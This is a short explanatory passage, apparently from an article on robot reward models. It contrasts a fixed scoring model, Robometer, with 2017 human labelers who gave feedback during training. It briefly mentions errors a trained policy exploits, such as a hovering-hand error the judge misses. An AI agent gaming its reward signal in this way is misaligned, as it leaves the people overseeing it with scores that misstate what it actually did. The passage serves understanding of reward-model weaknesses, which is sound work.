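Robometer also stayed fixed during training, whereas the labelers in 2017 kept judging the agent's latest behavior. Such feedback would probably have corrected the wrong-drawer error, which is visible on screen, but not the hovering-hand error.

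Keeping the judge fixed makes its errors easier to study. Robometer gives a video the same score before and after the policy is trained, so developers need to measure a weakness only once. A reward model that learns from human answers during training keeps changing, so developers would have to repeat the measurement.
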